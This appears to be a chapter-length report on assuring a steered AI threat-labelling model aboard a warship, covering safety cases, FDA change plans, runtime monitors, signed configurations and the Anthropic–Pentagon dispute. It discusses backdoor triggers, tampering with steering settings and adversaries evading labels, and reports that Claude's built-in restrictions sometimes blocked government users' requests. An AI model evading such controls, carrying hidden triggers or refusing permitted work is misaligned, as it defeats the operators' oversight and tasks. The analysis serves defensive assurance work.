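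The officers are one example. Suppose that during an exercise the ship meets the 200 skiffs described above and 24 attackers, and that the model labels every attacker hostile with or without the vector. The share of "hostile" labels that are correct is

24 / (24 + 24) = 50% with the vector, and 24 / (24 + 60) ≈ 29% without it.

Officers who have learned to expect a real attacker half the time may be too ready to fire after steering is switched off. The model's conversation history may also still contain assessments it wrote under steering. Engineers may have adjusted another program to suit the more cautious labels, for instance by lowering its alarm threshold.

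The navy can respond by making the switch-off a procedure rather than a single command, in which the crew clears the conversation, restores the settings of connected programs and warns every officer on watch. The crew should rehearse this procedure before deployment. The restored model will still have the fault the vector was added to correct, so the navy needs to decide whether the model is safe to use without it. It might be better to turn the model off altogether.

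All five claims have to hold at once, so 95% confidence in each guarantees only 75% confidence in the whole argument.

### Keeping the case current

Several methods help authors build a safety case for AI and revise it later. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is one that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It covers a machine-learning component in six stages:

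1. Define the component's role in the safety of the whole system.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the way the model learns.
5. Verify the trained model.
6. Justify its installation in the system.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If a later stage exposes a problem, engineers go back to an earlier one.

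Steering does not fit these stages exactly, because the model is not retrained. Engineers could reasonably treat the contrasting examples as the data and the calculation of the vector as the learning. They would still have to repeat the last two stages with the vector in place.

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write a complete public safety case for an experimental car system that detects pedestrians and brakes. This shows that engineers can complete the method. But the car existed only in a simulator, so nobody had to keep the case valid through years of updates.

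AMLAS relies on people to notice when a safety case is out of date. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a more continuous approach, the dynamic safety case. Engineers identify the claims and assumptions most likely to fail, monitor data about them, analyse how the data affect the argument, and change the case or the system in response.

For the ship's first claim, the case predicts that the steered model will label 12% of harmless skiffs hostile. Software could count these labels for every 100 skiffs that the crew later confirm were harmless, and mark the claim as doubtful if there are 20 or more. It would do so by chance about 1.5% of the time if the true rate were still 12%, and about 99% of the time if the vector had lost its effect and the rate had returned to 30%.

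Live data are much less useful for the second claim. A ship may go through a whole deployment without an attack, in which case a record of no missed attackers is not evidence for the claim. The navy would have to update that part of the case with simulated attacks and results from other ships. A display that showed all five claims in green might therefore mislead a commander about the one that matters most to the crew.

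There is no known public example of a military safety case that was kept up to date with live data throughout a system's service. So far the idea has only been demonstrated. In 2020, Asaadi, Denney, Pai and colleagues described a demonstration for software that keeps a taxiing aircraft close to the runway's centre line. A fleet in service would be a harder test because it would involve several contractors, classified data and crews with other duties.

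### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can be up to date and still be bad. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. Three design changes over about 20 years had created the danger. Around 1969 engineers fitted the duct, around 1979 they added a cooling system that used it, and around 1989 they installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling.

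A safety case should have exposed this combination. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared one between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented its results with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry.

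Officers could make the same mistake with the steered model. If they have used the original for a year without an accident, they may assume that the steered one is safe too, and write the safety case to confirm that assumption. Successive small changes could also combine as they did on the Nimrod. A steering vector, a new system prompt and an updated sensor might each pass review without anybody examining the three together. A dynamic safety case would not necessarily help, because software can keep a document up to date without anybody thinking about what the document leaves out.

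The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the people who buy and operate aircraft. It also made named commanders, known as duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter and clearer safety cases that operators helped to write. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for danger, but the ministry still calls them safety cases.

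Standard 00-056 now requires contractors to design their work so that it can reveal counter-evidence. Where the contract requires it, they must also write commanders a summary of the assumptions and limits for safe use. For the ship, a single page stating that nobody has tested the vector on wooden boats might be more useful than the full case, because an officer may be more likely to read it.

### Do AI companies' safety cases meet defence standards?

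AI companies have also adopted the term "safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the companies have made it meaningless. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones that make it easier to put AI into military use.

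Khlaaf and Myers West's main complaint concerns the level of acceptable risk. In traditional safety engineering, society or a regulator sets a limit, and the safety case must show that the system stays within it. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who suggested that nuclear power should never expose anyone to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses the order by using a safety case to set the limit. They also criticise companies for claiming that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or attaching a number to it.

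A numerical failure rate can be compared with safety integrity levels, a traditional scale that they reproduce. The scale grades a protective function by how often it fails when needed. Level 1, the lowest, allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, level 2 allows 0.1% to 1%, and level 4 allows no more than 0.01%. The ship's model protects the crew by labelling attackers. Its original test included 60 attackers, which supports a miss rate of up to 5%. If the 30,000 contacts in the paired comparison included 600 attackers and the vector caused no new misses, the vector adds at most 3/600, or 0.5%, to that rate. The total of up to 5.5% falls within level 1.

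The limit of 0.11% for all contacts would appear to put the model in level 2, but most of those contacts never needed the protection. A supplier could truthfully quote the better figure and still mislead the navy. Even level 1 would require evidence of careful development as well as the right failure rate.

Those who favour adapting safety cases to AI reply that the old methods need extending. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2025) keeps the traditional attention to context and to proportionate treatment of risk, but also covers ethical questions and the unexpected behaviour of general-purpose models. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that this approach still lacks concrete limits on risk.

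Adaptation need not fall below defence standards, because British rules already allow some of it. Standard 00-056 lets contractors make a different argument when they cannot trace a safety requirement to a particular part of a machine-learning system, but it does not let them decide whether to accept the risk. The criticism is therefore strongest where a company both sets the limit and judges whether its own model meets it. It is weaker as a comparison of documents, since the companies wrote their frameworks mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not about any particular weapon. A navy that bought a model on the basis of such a framework would still need its own safety case.

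British policy and its critics differ more sharply over comparisons with people. JSP 936 allows staff to argue that an AI system is acceptable if its specific risk is no greater than that of the people or technology it replaces. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a limit because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Suppose officers working alone and the steered model each miss 2% of attackers. The officers' misses have various causes, such as tiredness or bad weather, but the model always misses the net-trailing boats described earlier, and an enemy could copy that tactic. The navy could use the officers' average miss rate as one limit, but it would also need a limit on the miss rate for any single type of attack.

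## Changes approved in advance, with limits and monitoring

Engineers have to revise the safety case each time they compute a new vector, and officials have to approve the revision. If the navy expects a new vector every few months, it could instead agree a change envelope, a set of modifications that officials accept in advance, with limits, tests and conditions for withdrawal.

When officials approve each change separately, they see the actual vector and its test results, but the ship has to wait for their approval. They could instead approve the supplier's process and let the supplier release whatever it considers ready. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried this with nine companies in a pilot that began in 2017. It concluded in 2022 that it would need new legal powers to run such a scheme permanently. Approving a process is quick, but it doesn't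 limit how the product may change. With an envelope, officials decide what kinds of vector are allowed and which tests each one must pass, but they do not see every vector. The rules on parameter data in aviation software are a narrow version of this idea.

### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA also has the most developed civil version of a change envelope. A maker that wants to change an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. Under a law of December 2022, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in an application. Once the agency has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of guidance from December 2024, sets out the FDA's current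 recommendations.

In the 2024 text, the FDA asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states how often the maker expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
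- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

The maker has to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, which prevents a series of small losses from going unnoticed. If a change fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and drop the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

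One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the ship's problem. Hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to claim that improvement, because the plan contains no test of predictions. In another example, a maker has to apply again because it carried out a planned change to ventilator software but judged the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

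A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA's examples also exclude three changes that the plan did not provide for: a new type of camera, a new patient population, and a version for patients instead of doctors. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

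Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe a plan in use for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when these data are missing. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required them to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more in sensitivity. The first version detected 34 of the 83 cases and the second detected 37, a gain of 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The second version therefore passed, although a difference of three patients is weak evidence that it is better.

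Some of the researchers work for the maker, and the 300 patients were the same ones whose data had supported the first version's authorisation. The margin is also far too wide for the ship, because a navy that accepted a loss of up to 10 points could end up with a model that missed almost one more attacker in every ten.

Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently counted differently, but in both, most devices had no plan. The reasons are unclear, though one may be that a maker has to know what it will want to change before it has sold the device.

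The FDA has also not settled how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative models, and was still asking for comments on this in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). A navy can borrow the structure of the plans, but it will not find established pass marks for a model that writes assessments.

### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the rules, after a "substantial modification". Under the Act's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and documented them. The Act's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not cover a vector that engineers compute and install by hand. However, the Act's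 general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment, so installing a planned vector would probably not count as one.

The Act gives less guidance than the FDA on what a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about future changes. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European navy could copy the rule but would not have to follow it.

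### Runtime monitors in aviation

The FDA's plans rely mainly on tests that makers run before a change. Aviation engineers have a way to limit the harm if a component misbehaves in flight, whatever the tests found. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller operates until a monitor finds that the system is about to leave the region from which the simple controller could recover, and then the simple controller takes over.

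The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. Suppose a drone must stay above 150 metres and is descending at a steady v = 50 metres per second. The simple controller needs t = 1 second to respond, and then pulls up with an acceleration of a = 10 metres per second squared. Before the drone levels out, it loses

v × t + v² / (2 × a) = 50 + 125 = 175 metres

so the monitor must switch controllers at 325 metres. The reason for the descent does not enter the calculation. Engineers could retrain or steer the neural network that flies the drone, and the same monitor would still keep it off the ground, as long as the altimeter and the simple controller worked.

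The standards body ASTM International turned this approach, known as runtime assurance, into an aviation standard called F3269. The current edition, ASTM (2021), covers functions not built to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. The architecture consists of an input manager, a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch. One worked example is a machine-learning autopilot. iTeh Standards' *ASTM F3269-21*, a seller's summary, lists among the standard's advantages that engineers can upgrade a system without recertifying all of it, which a navy would also want for steering.

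Another of ASTM's examples is a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. The US Air Force has used one on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a map of the terrain and, if the pilot does not react in time, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

NASA has tested monitors for a wider range of hazards. Ancel (2024) describes a flight campaign in which an aircraft carried several functions built on runtime assurance, including one that assessed risks such as loss of control during the flight. One set of tests examined whether the equipment could reduce risk when there were several hazards. In the next set, the equipment automatically directed the aircraft in response to hazards. The tests took the method from detecting a hazard to manoeuvring a real aircraft, but a planned campaign provides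 much less evidence about how often a monitor would miss a hazard in years of ordinary service.

Runtime assurance also suits some AI pilots. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies it to a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation, with a monitor to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

### When there is no simple check

An instrument can measure altitude, distance and position independently of the AI model. Whether a boat is hostile, however, depends on what the people aboard intend, and the navy would not need the model if a simple rule could determine that reliably.

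A monitor on the ship could still measure how soon a boat might arrive. If the crew need 150 seconds to identify and stop a boat and 30 seconds to notice an alert, the monitor should alert them when

distance / closing speed < 180 seconds

The rule triggers an alert when a boat is three minutes away at its current closing speed, whatever label the model has given it. For a boat closing at 20 metres per second, that is at 3.6 kilometres. But a fishing skiff closing at 10 metres per second would also trigger an alert, at 1.8 kilometres. An alert that only prompts an officer to look is less dangerous than a "hostile" label, although officers who receive too many alerts will start to ignore them. An enemy could also defeat the rule by drifting to within a kilometre at 2 metres per second and then accelerating to 20. The boat would appear to be 500 seconds away until it accelerated, when the crew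 would have 50 seconds left.

The monitor suggested for the safety case, which alerts the crew when the steered and original models disagree, would also be practical. The models disagreed in 2% of cases in the paired comparison. At that rate, a ship that assesses 2,000 contacts a day would get about 40 alerts, which the officers could reasonably check.

The ship also lacks an obvious safe fallback. Switching the vector off moves the risk from the crew back to the fishermen, whereas an aircraft about to hit the ground is almost always safer if it climbs. The most defensible fallback is probably to withhold the model's labels for small boats and have officers classify them by hand. This works only if the officers have practised and the water is not too crowded.

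Software can check the vector's settings much more reliably than it can check the model's judgements. It can confirm the file, layer and strength before every assessment and refuse anything outside the envelope. A vector inside the envelope can still cause mistakes, so the navy has to rely on tests to keep harmful vectors out.

### A draft envelope for the ship

No armed force appears to have published a change envelope for steering. The draft below is an illustration, and its numbers would need adjusting to the ship.

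| Provision | Draft |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fewer false "hostile" labels on small boats in named waters |
| Fixed items | Model weights, hook, serving software, system prompt and sensors |
| Permitted change | A new vector, made by the approved method, that replaces the old one |
| Layer and strength | Layer 20 only, at a strength of 0.25 or 0.5 chosen before testing, with a cap on the vector's length |
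| Test of benefit | At most half the original model's false labels, on skiffs the engineers did not use to make the vector |
| Test of harm | Among 820 attackers, none that the original model caught and the steered one misses |
| Search for weaknesses | Testers playing the enemy find no practical way to suppress the "hostile" label |
| Attempts | Three vectors, after which engineers must go back to the officials |
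| Automatic withdrawal | Wrong file or setting, a failed log, 20 or more false labels among 100 skiffs confirmed harmless, or changed labels on more than 4% of a day's contacts |
| Fallback | The system withholds labels for small boats and alerts the officers on watch |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as a fixed item changes |

The limits on layer, strength and length keep new vectors close to conditions already tested. However, a short vector in a bad direction can still do harm, so the test for harm matters more than the limits.

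That test has to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose a bad vector makes the model miss an extra 0.5% of attackers. In a test with 600 attackers, it would pass about 5% of the time. If engineers tried ten such vectors, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

even if they acted honestly and used new contacts every time. With 820 attackers, a bad vector passes only about 1.6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three would pass is about 5%. The disadvantage is that good vectors often fail as well. One that added only 0.1% to the miss rate would pass 44% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three such vectors would pass is 82%. The three tests would need nearly 2,500 attackers in total, most of them simulated.

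The 4% withdrawal limit is twice the rate of changed labels in the paired comparison. If the ship exceeds it, local traffic probably differs from the test contacts. The withdrawal limit of 20 false labels and the rule against restoring the original model without warning the officers both come from the safety case.

If no attacks occurred during a deployment, none of these conditions would reveal that the vector was hiding attackers. The expiry date provides some protection because it forces the navy to test again using current intelligence about enemy tactics.

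Several changes would fall outside the envelope even if they looked minor, including a second vector alongside the first, a different layer, an edit to the weights, a new system prompt and a retrained model. Using the vector on aircraft or missiles, or in other waters, would also need new approval, as would connecting the model to a weapon. So would a vector that made the model more likely to call boats hostile, because the tests were designed for the opposite change. If a vector also made the model better at recognising smugglers, officers could not rely on that ability until somebody had tested it, just as the hospital software's maker could not advertise its predictions.

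The US directive on autonomous weapons has no procedure for approving an envelope. Presumably, the reviewers could write one into the scope of their approval, and later vectors within the envelope would then not need a new senior review. British rules fit better because JSP 936 already requires procedures for assuring any AI intended to be modified.

### The case against advance approval

Critics can object that advance approval allows changes nobody has examined. Officials sign the envelope before the later vectors exist, so they are approving a description and a set of tests, and a flaw in the tests will affect every vector that follows. For example, if the test contacts include no wooden boats, three vectors in a row could fail on wooden boats and still pass the tests. The medical precedent is also weaker than it looks, because an enemy, unlike a lung disease, will change its behaviour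 to deceive the software.

Supporters reply that slow approval leaves known faults in service. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for managing changes to medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation and that current frameworks offer no systematic response when performance drifts. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients. Suppose the ship meets 50 harmless skiffs a day, and a vector would reduce the share labelled hostile from 30% to 12%. If approval takes 60 days, the delay causes

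(0.30 − 0.12) × 50 × 60 = 540

additional false labels. But the navy does not have to leave those labels on the screen while it waits. It could withhold them, in which case the delay would cost the officers time instead of endangering fishermen. The argument for speed is therefore strongest where the crew cannot manage without the model, such as in a crowded strait.

Supporters also argue, more convincingly, that reviewing each vector separately would reveal less than the objection assumes. Nobody can tell what a vector will do by reading its thousands of numbers, so the reviewers would depend on much the same tests. They could, however, make a fresh judgement about whether the tests still suit the ship's situation. The navy could keep some of that benefit by reviewing the first vector in full before the envelope takes effect, then doing the same for a random sample of later vectors. If a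 full review found a danger that the standard tests had missed, the navy should suspend the envelope and recheck every vector approved under it.

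## Who may change a fielded model

A change envelope limits which vectors the navy may install, but it offers no protection if someone outside the process can install one anyway. The people who have the access to files and computers needed to change a model may not be the people whom laws, contracts and orders authorise to change it.

### Ability and authority

The technician who maintains the ship's server can probably load a steering vector but has no authority to choose one. Conversely, the programme office, which manages the system's purchase and upkeep, may have the authority to correct the model but no means to do so, because the supplier keeps the weights or the legal right to alter them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* points out that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it intellectual property rights before it can modify and upgrade their AI systems.

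The table shows one possible way to divide the ability and the authority to change the ship's model. The entries are inferences, because no published rule assigns these roles for steering.

| Who | How they could change the model | Authority they might have |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Deliver a new model or vector, or change settings on servers it runs | Whatever the contract allows and officials approve |
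| Programme office | Order a change, or make one if it has the files and rights | To propose changes and install approved ones |
| Ship's technicians | Load files into the serving software | To install approved files only |
| Officer on watch | Turn a dial or rewrite a system prompt | To choose among tested settings |
| Intruder | Steal a password or plant a file | None |

An intruder who steals a technician's password can do everything the technician can. Each person who can change the model therefore adds a route for attack, even if that person is trustworthy.

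### The June 2026 memorandum

The presidential memorandum that ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive also defines two kinds of control over models. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A steering vector fits the definition of steerability well, but so does retraining, so an agency could comply without using a vector.

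The memorandum's assurance clause requires agencies to adopt steerable and controllable AI. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. These requirements are compatible, but an intruder who gained control of the hook that lets the navy steer its model could use it to steer the model too.

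The clause is stricter than a ban on misconduct because it concerns what a supplier is able to do. A contract can forbid a supplier to alter the ship's model, but a supplier with an administrator's account could still do it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* treats the clause mainly as a duty to write suitable contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises it as a demand for "no 'kill switches'", backed by the threat of ending the contract. That threat may deter a supplier, but it would not help a crew whose model changed during an attack. The navy would have to remove the supplier's access to satisfy the clause's literal wording.

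The memorandum does not define "materially". Suppose the supplier raises the vector's strength from 0.25 to 0.30 after a complaint about false alarms. The supplier could call the change immaterial because it altered only one number and the model still does the same job, but the navy could call it material if the model then missed more attackers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* omits the word and describes a ban on modifying a system without prior approval. The fact sheet does not override the memorandum, but it suggests a broad reading. A contract could settle this by treating every change to the weights, vector, layer, strength, system prompt or serving software as material unless it falls within an agreed change envelope.

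The clause also leaves out the government's own staff, so a sailor who loaded an untested vector might break other rules, but not this one. The clause does not specify which official has to approve a change either.

Two further documents could fill some of these gaps. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to draw up baseline security practices for AI and to submit standard test methods. The methods must cover sustaining high-security systems as well as checking them at the start. White House officials will review both documents before publication, and parts of the test methods may be classified, so the documents might not be public by the deadline.

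*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the US standards agency NIST unveiled a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In October the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published advice with NIST and others on preparing for and managing incidents that involve what they call super intelligence (NSA, 2026). It is unclear whether the platform or the advice is part of the work that the memorandum ordered.

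### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The assurance clause closely matches a fear the Pentagon had expressed three months earlier about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

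The Pentagon argues that the government decides how its forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier who can forbid a lawful use has a veto over operations. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He later added that, in negotiations, the company had expected officials to call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. The government's lawyers eventually based their case on a different risk, that a supplier the government could not trust might deliver a poisoned update.

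Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail and that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also believes that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never tried to limit particular operations. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also submitted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Its usage limits are contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing.

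Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had not rebutted the evidence about access. She also noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so this risk was not unique to Anthropic.

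The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. It asked both sides whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion 2–1. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

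The two rulings conflict less about the technology than their outcomes suggest, because a company can shape a model's refusals in training and have no access to the model afterwards. These refusals may come from choosing the wrong version of the model. In one incident discussed in the California case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

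Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case. The government was expected to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

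In its evidence, Anthropic described a deployed model as static because the company has to train a new model to replace it. That is a fair description of the weights, but whoever runs the serving software may still be able to steer the model. On the Pentagon's systems, that would be the department or its contractors, and a rule aimed only at the company that trained the model would not cover them.

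### Enforcing authority

The navy needs the ship's computers to reject unauthorised changes, and the basic tool for this is a digital signature. An approving official's computer reduces a file to a short code, much like a checksum, and signs it with a secret key. The ship holds a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot create them. If someone alters even one number in the file, the check fails.

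Officials should sign a single list that identifies the weights, steering vector, layer, strength, system prompt, hook and serving software. A checksum on the weights does not detect steering, because the vector is never part of the weights. If officials signed only the weights and the vector, someone could still change the vector's layer and strength. The list also needs an expiry date, because the signature on a withdrawn vector remains valid and a ship's crew who are out of contact may not hear of the withdrawal.

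An intruder could also change the settings in memory after the computer has checked the files. The ship can check for this by running a fixed test contact at intervals and comparing the activations with recorded values. In the earlier example, the contact (2, 1) and the vector (−1, 2) give (1.75, 1.5) at a strength of 0.25 and (1.5, 2) at 0.5. If the signed list specifies 0.25 and the test returns (1.5, 2), somebody has doubled the strength. The test would miss conditional steering that did not fire on that contact. It also has to run on separate equipment, since an intruder who controlled the serving software could fake the expected numbers.

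Access controls should prevent the engineer who makes a vector from approving it and the technician who installs it from editing it. The vLLM plug-in described earlier lets an individual request override the steering settings, which is convenient in a laboratory. On the ship, the software should ignore any override from an officer's console unless it selects a tested setting.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide a change afterwards. Each entry gets a code calculated from the entry and the previous code. A toy version could multiply the previous code by 3, add the new entry and keep the last digit. Starting from 0, the entries 2, 5 and 4 produce the codes 2, 1 and 7. If someone later changes the first entry to 3, the codes become 3, 4 and 6, and the last one no longer matches. Real logs use codes that nobody can feasibly forge. Even so, an intruder who controlled the whole log could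 recalculate every code, so the ship should regularly send the latest one ashore or copy it to a device that nobody can overwrite.

Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest or compromised official. Suppose ten people can approve a vector, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If one approval is enough, the chance that an attacker controls it is

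1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If a vector needs two approvals, the attacker must control at least two of the ten, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. The benefit is much smaller if both people use the same insecure computer, or if the second signs whatever the first has signed. Two honest officials can also make the same mistake when they rely on the same test report. The rule should not apply in emergencies. Any officer on watch should be able to withhold the model's labels without a second signature, because people could die during the delay.

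### Supplier-hosted and open-weight models

How far the navy can enforce any of this depends on who runs the model. A supplier can host the model on its own servers or deliver it to run on military ones. The navy can also download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and run it without the developer's help. The comparison below is an inference from how each arrangement works.

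| | On the supplier's servers | Supplier's model on military servers | Open-weight model run by the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can steer it | The supplier, and the navy if the supplier allows it | Whoever runs the servers, if the software permits | The navy |
| Who can cut off access | The supplier | The navy, though the supplier can withhold new versions | The navy |
| What the navy can inspect | Outputs and any records that the supplier shares | The serving software, and the weights if the contract allows | Everything |
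| What an enemy can study | The model's answers, if it can get an account | Little, unless it steals a copy | A full copy of the original model |

The first arrangement is hard to reconcile with the assurance clause, read literally, because a company that runs the servers can always switch them off or change what runs on them. It would also leave the ship without its model whenever the satellite link failed. Its advantages are that the supplier's specialists maintain the system and nobody aboard can tamper with the weights.

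The supplier of an open-weight model cannot control it once others have the weights, but might have trained it to behave differently when a particular phrase appears. Someone with all the weights may still be unable to find that trigger. The enemy can also download the same model and try thousands of simulated approaches to find ones that avoid a "hostile" label. Keeping the steering vector secret would help only partly, since an approach that avoids the label with the original model may well avoid it with the steered one.

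The open-weight option also gives the most power to the navy's own technicians, who could steer or edit the model without asking anyone. It is the best choice for a ship that must work out of contact, if the navy has the staff to sign, test and log every change. Without that staff, a supplier's model on military servers is probably safer, because fewer people can alter it.

### What operators need to know

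Even an authorised change can be dangerous if the officers on watch do not know about it. In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that airline pilots sometimes lost track of which mode their automated flight systems were in, especially when the mode had changed without a direct command from them. Conditional steering could cause the same confusion, because it switches on when a contact appears.

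A change can also make a tool more accurate but its users less effective. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which people decided whether to accept a model's recommendations and learned from experience when to trust it. An update that made the model more accurate could still reduce the combined performance of person and model if it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the model. The participants did a simple online task, so the size of the effect may be different on a warship, but the mechanism is probably the same.

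Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, the vector corrects 36 false labels but makes the model miss five of the 20 attackers instead of one. If the original model calls 60 harmless boats hostile, it is right 939 times. With the vector on, accuracy rises from 93.9% to 97.1%, and compatibility looks excellent at

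935 / 939 ≈ 99.6%

For attackers alone, however, accuracy is 15/19, or about 79%. Officers who had learned that the model caught nearly every attacker would now be wrong to rely on that, and they could not tell this from the overall accuracy figure.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of changing automation without its users' knowledge. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and during development extended it to lower speeds and made its commands stronger. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extension to lower speeds. The manuals and training did not mention the software. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. Airlines had received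 instructions for dealing with the fault before the second crash, so a written notice is not enough if crews have not practised the response under realistic conditions.

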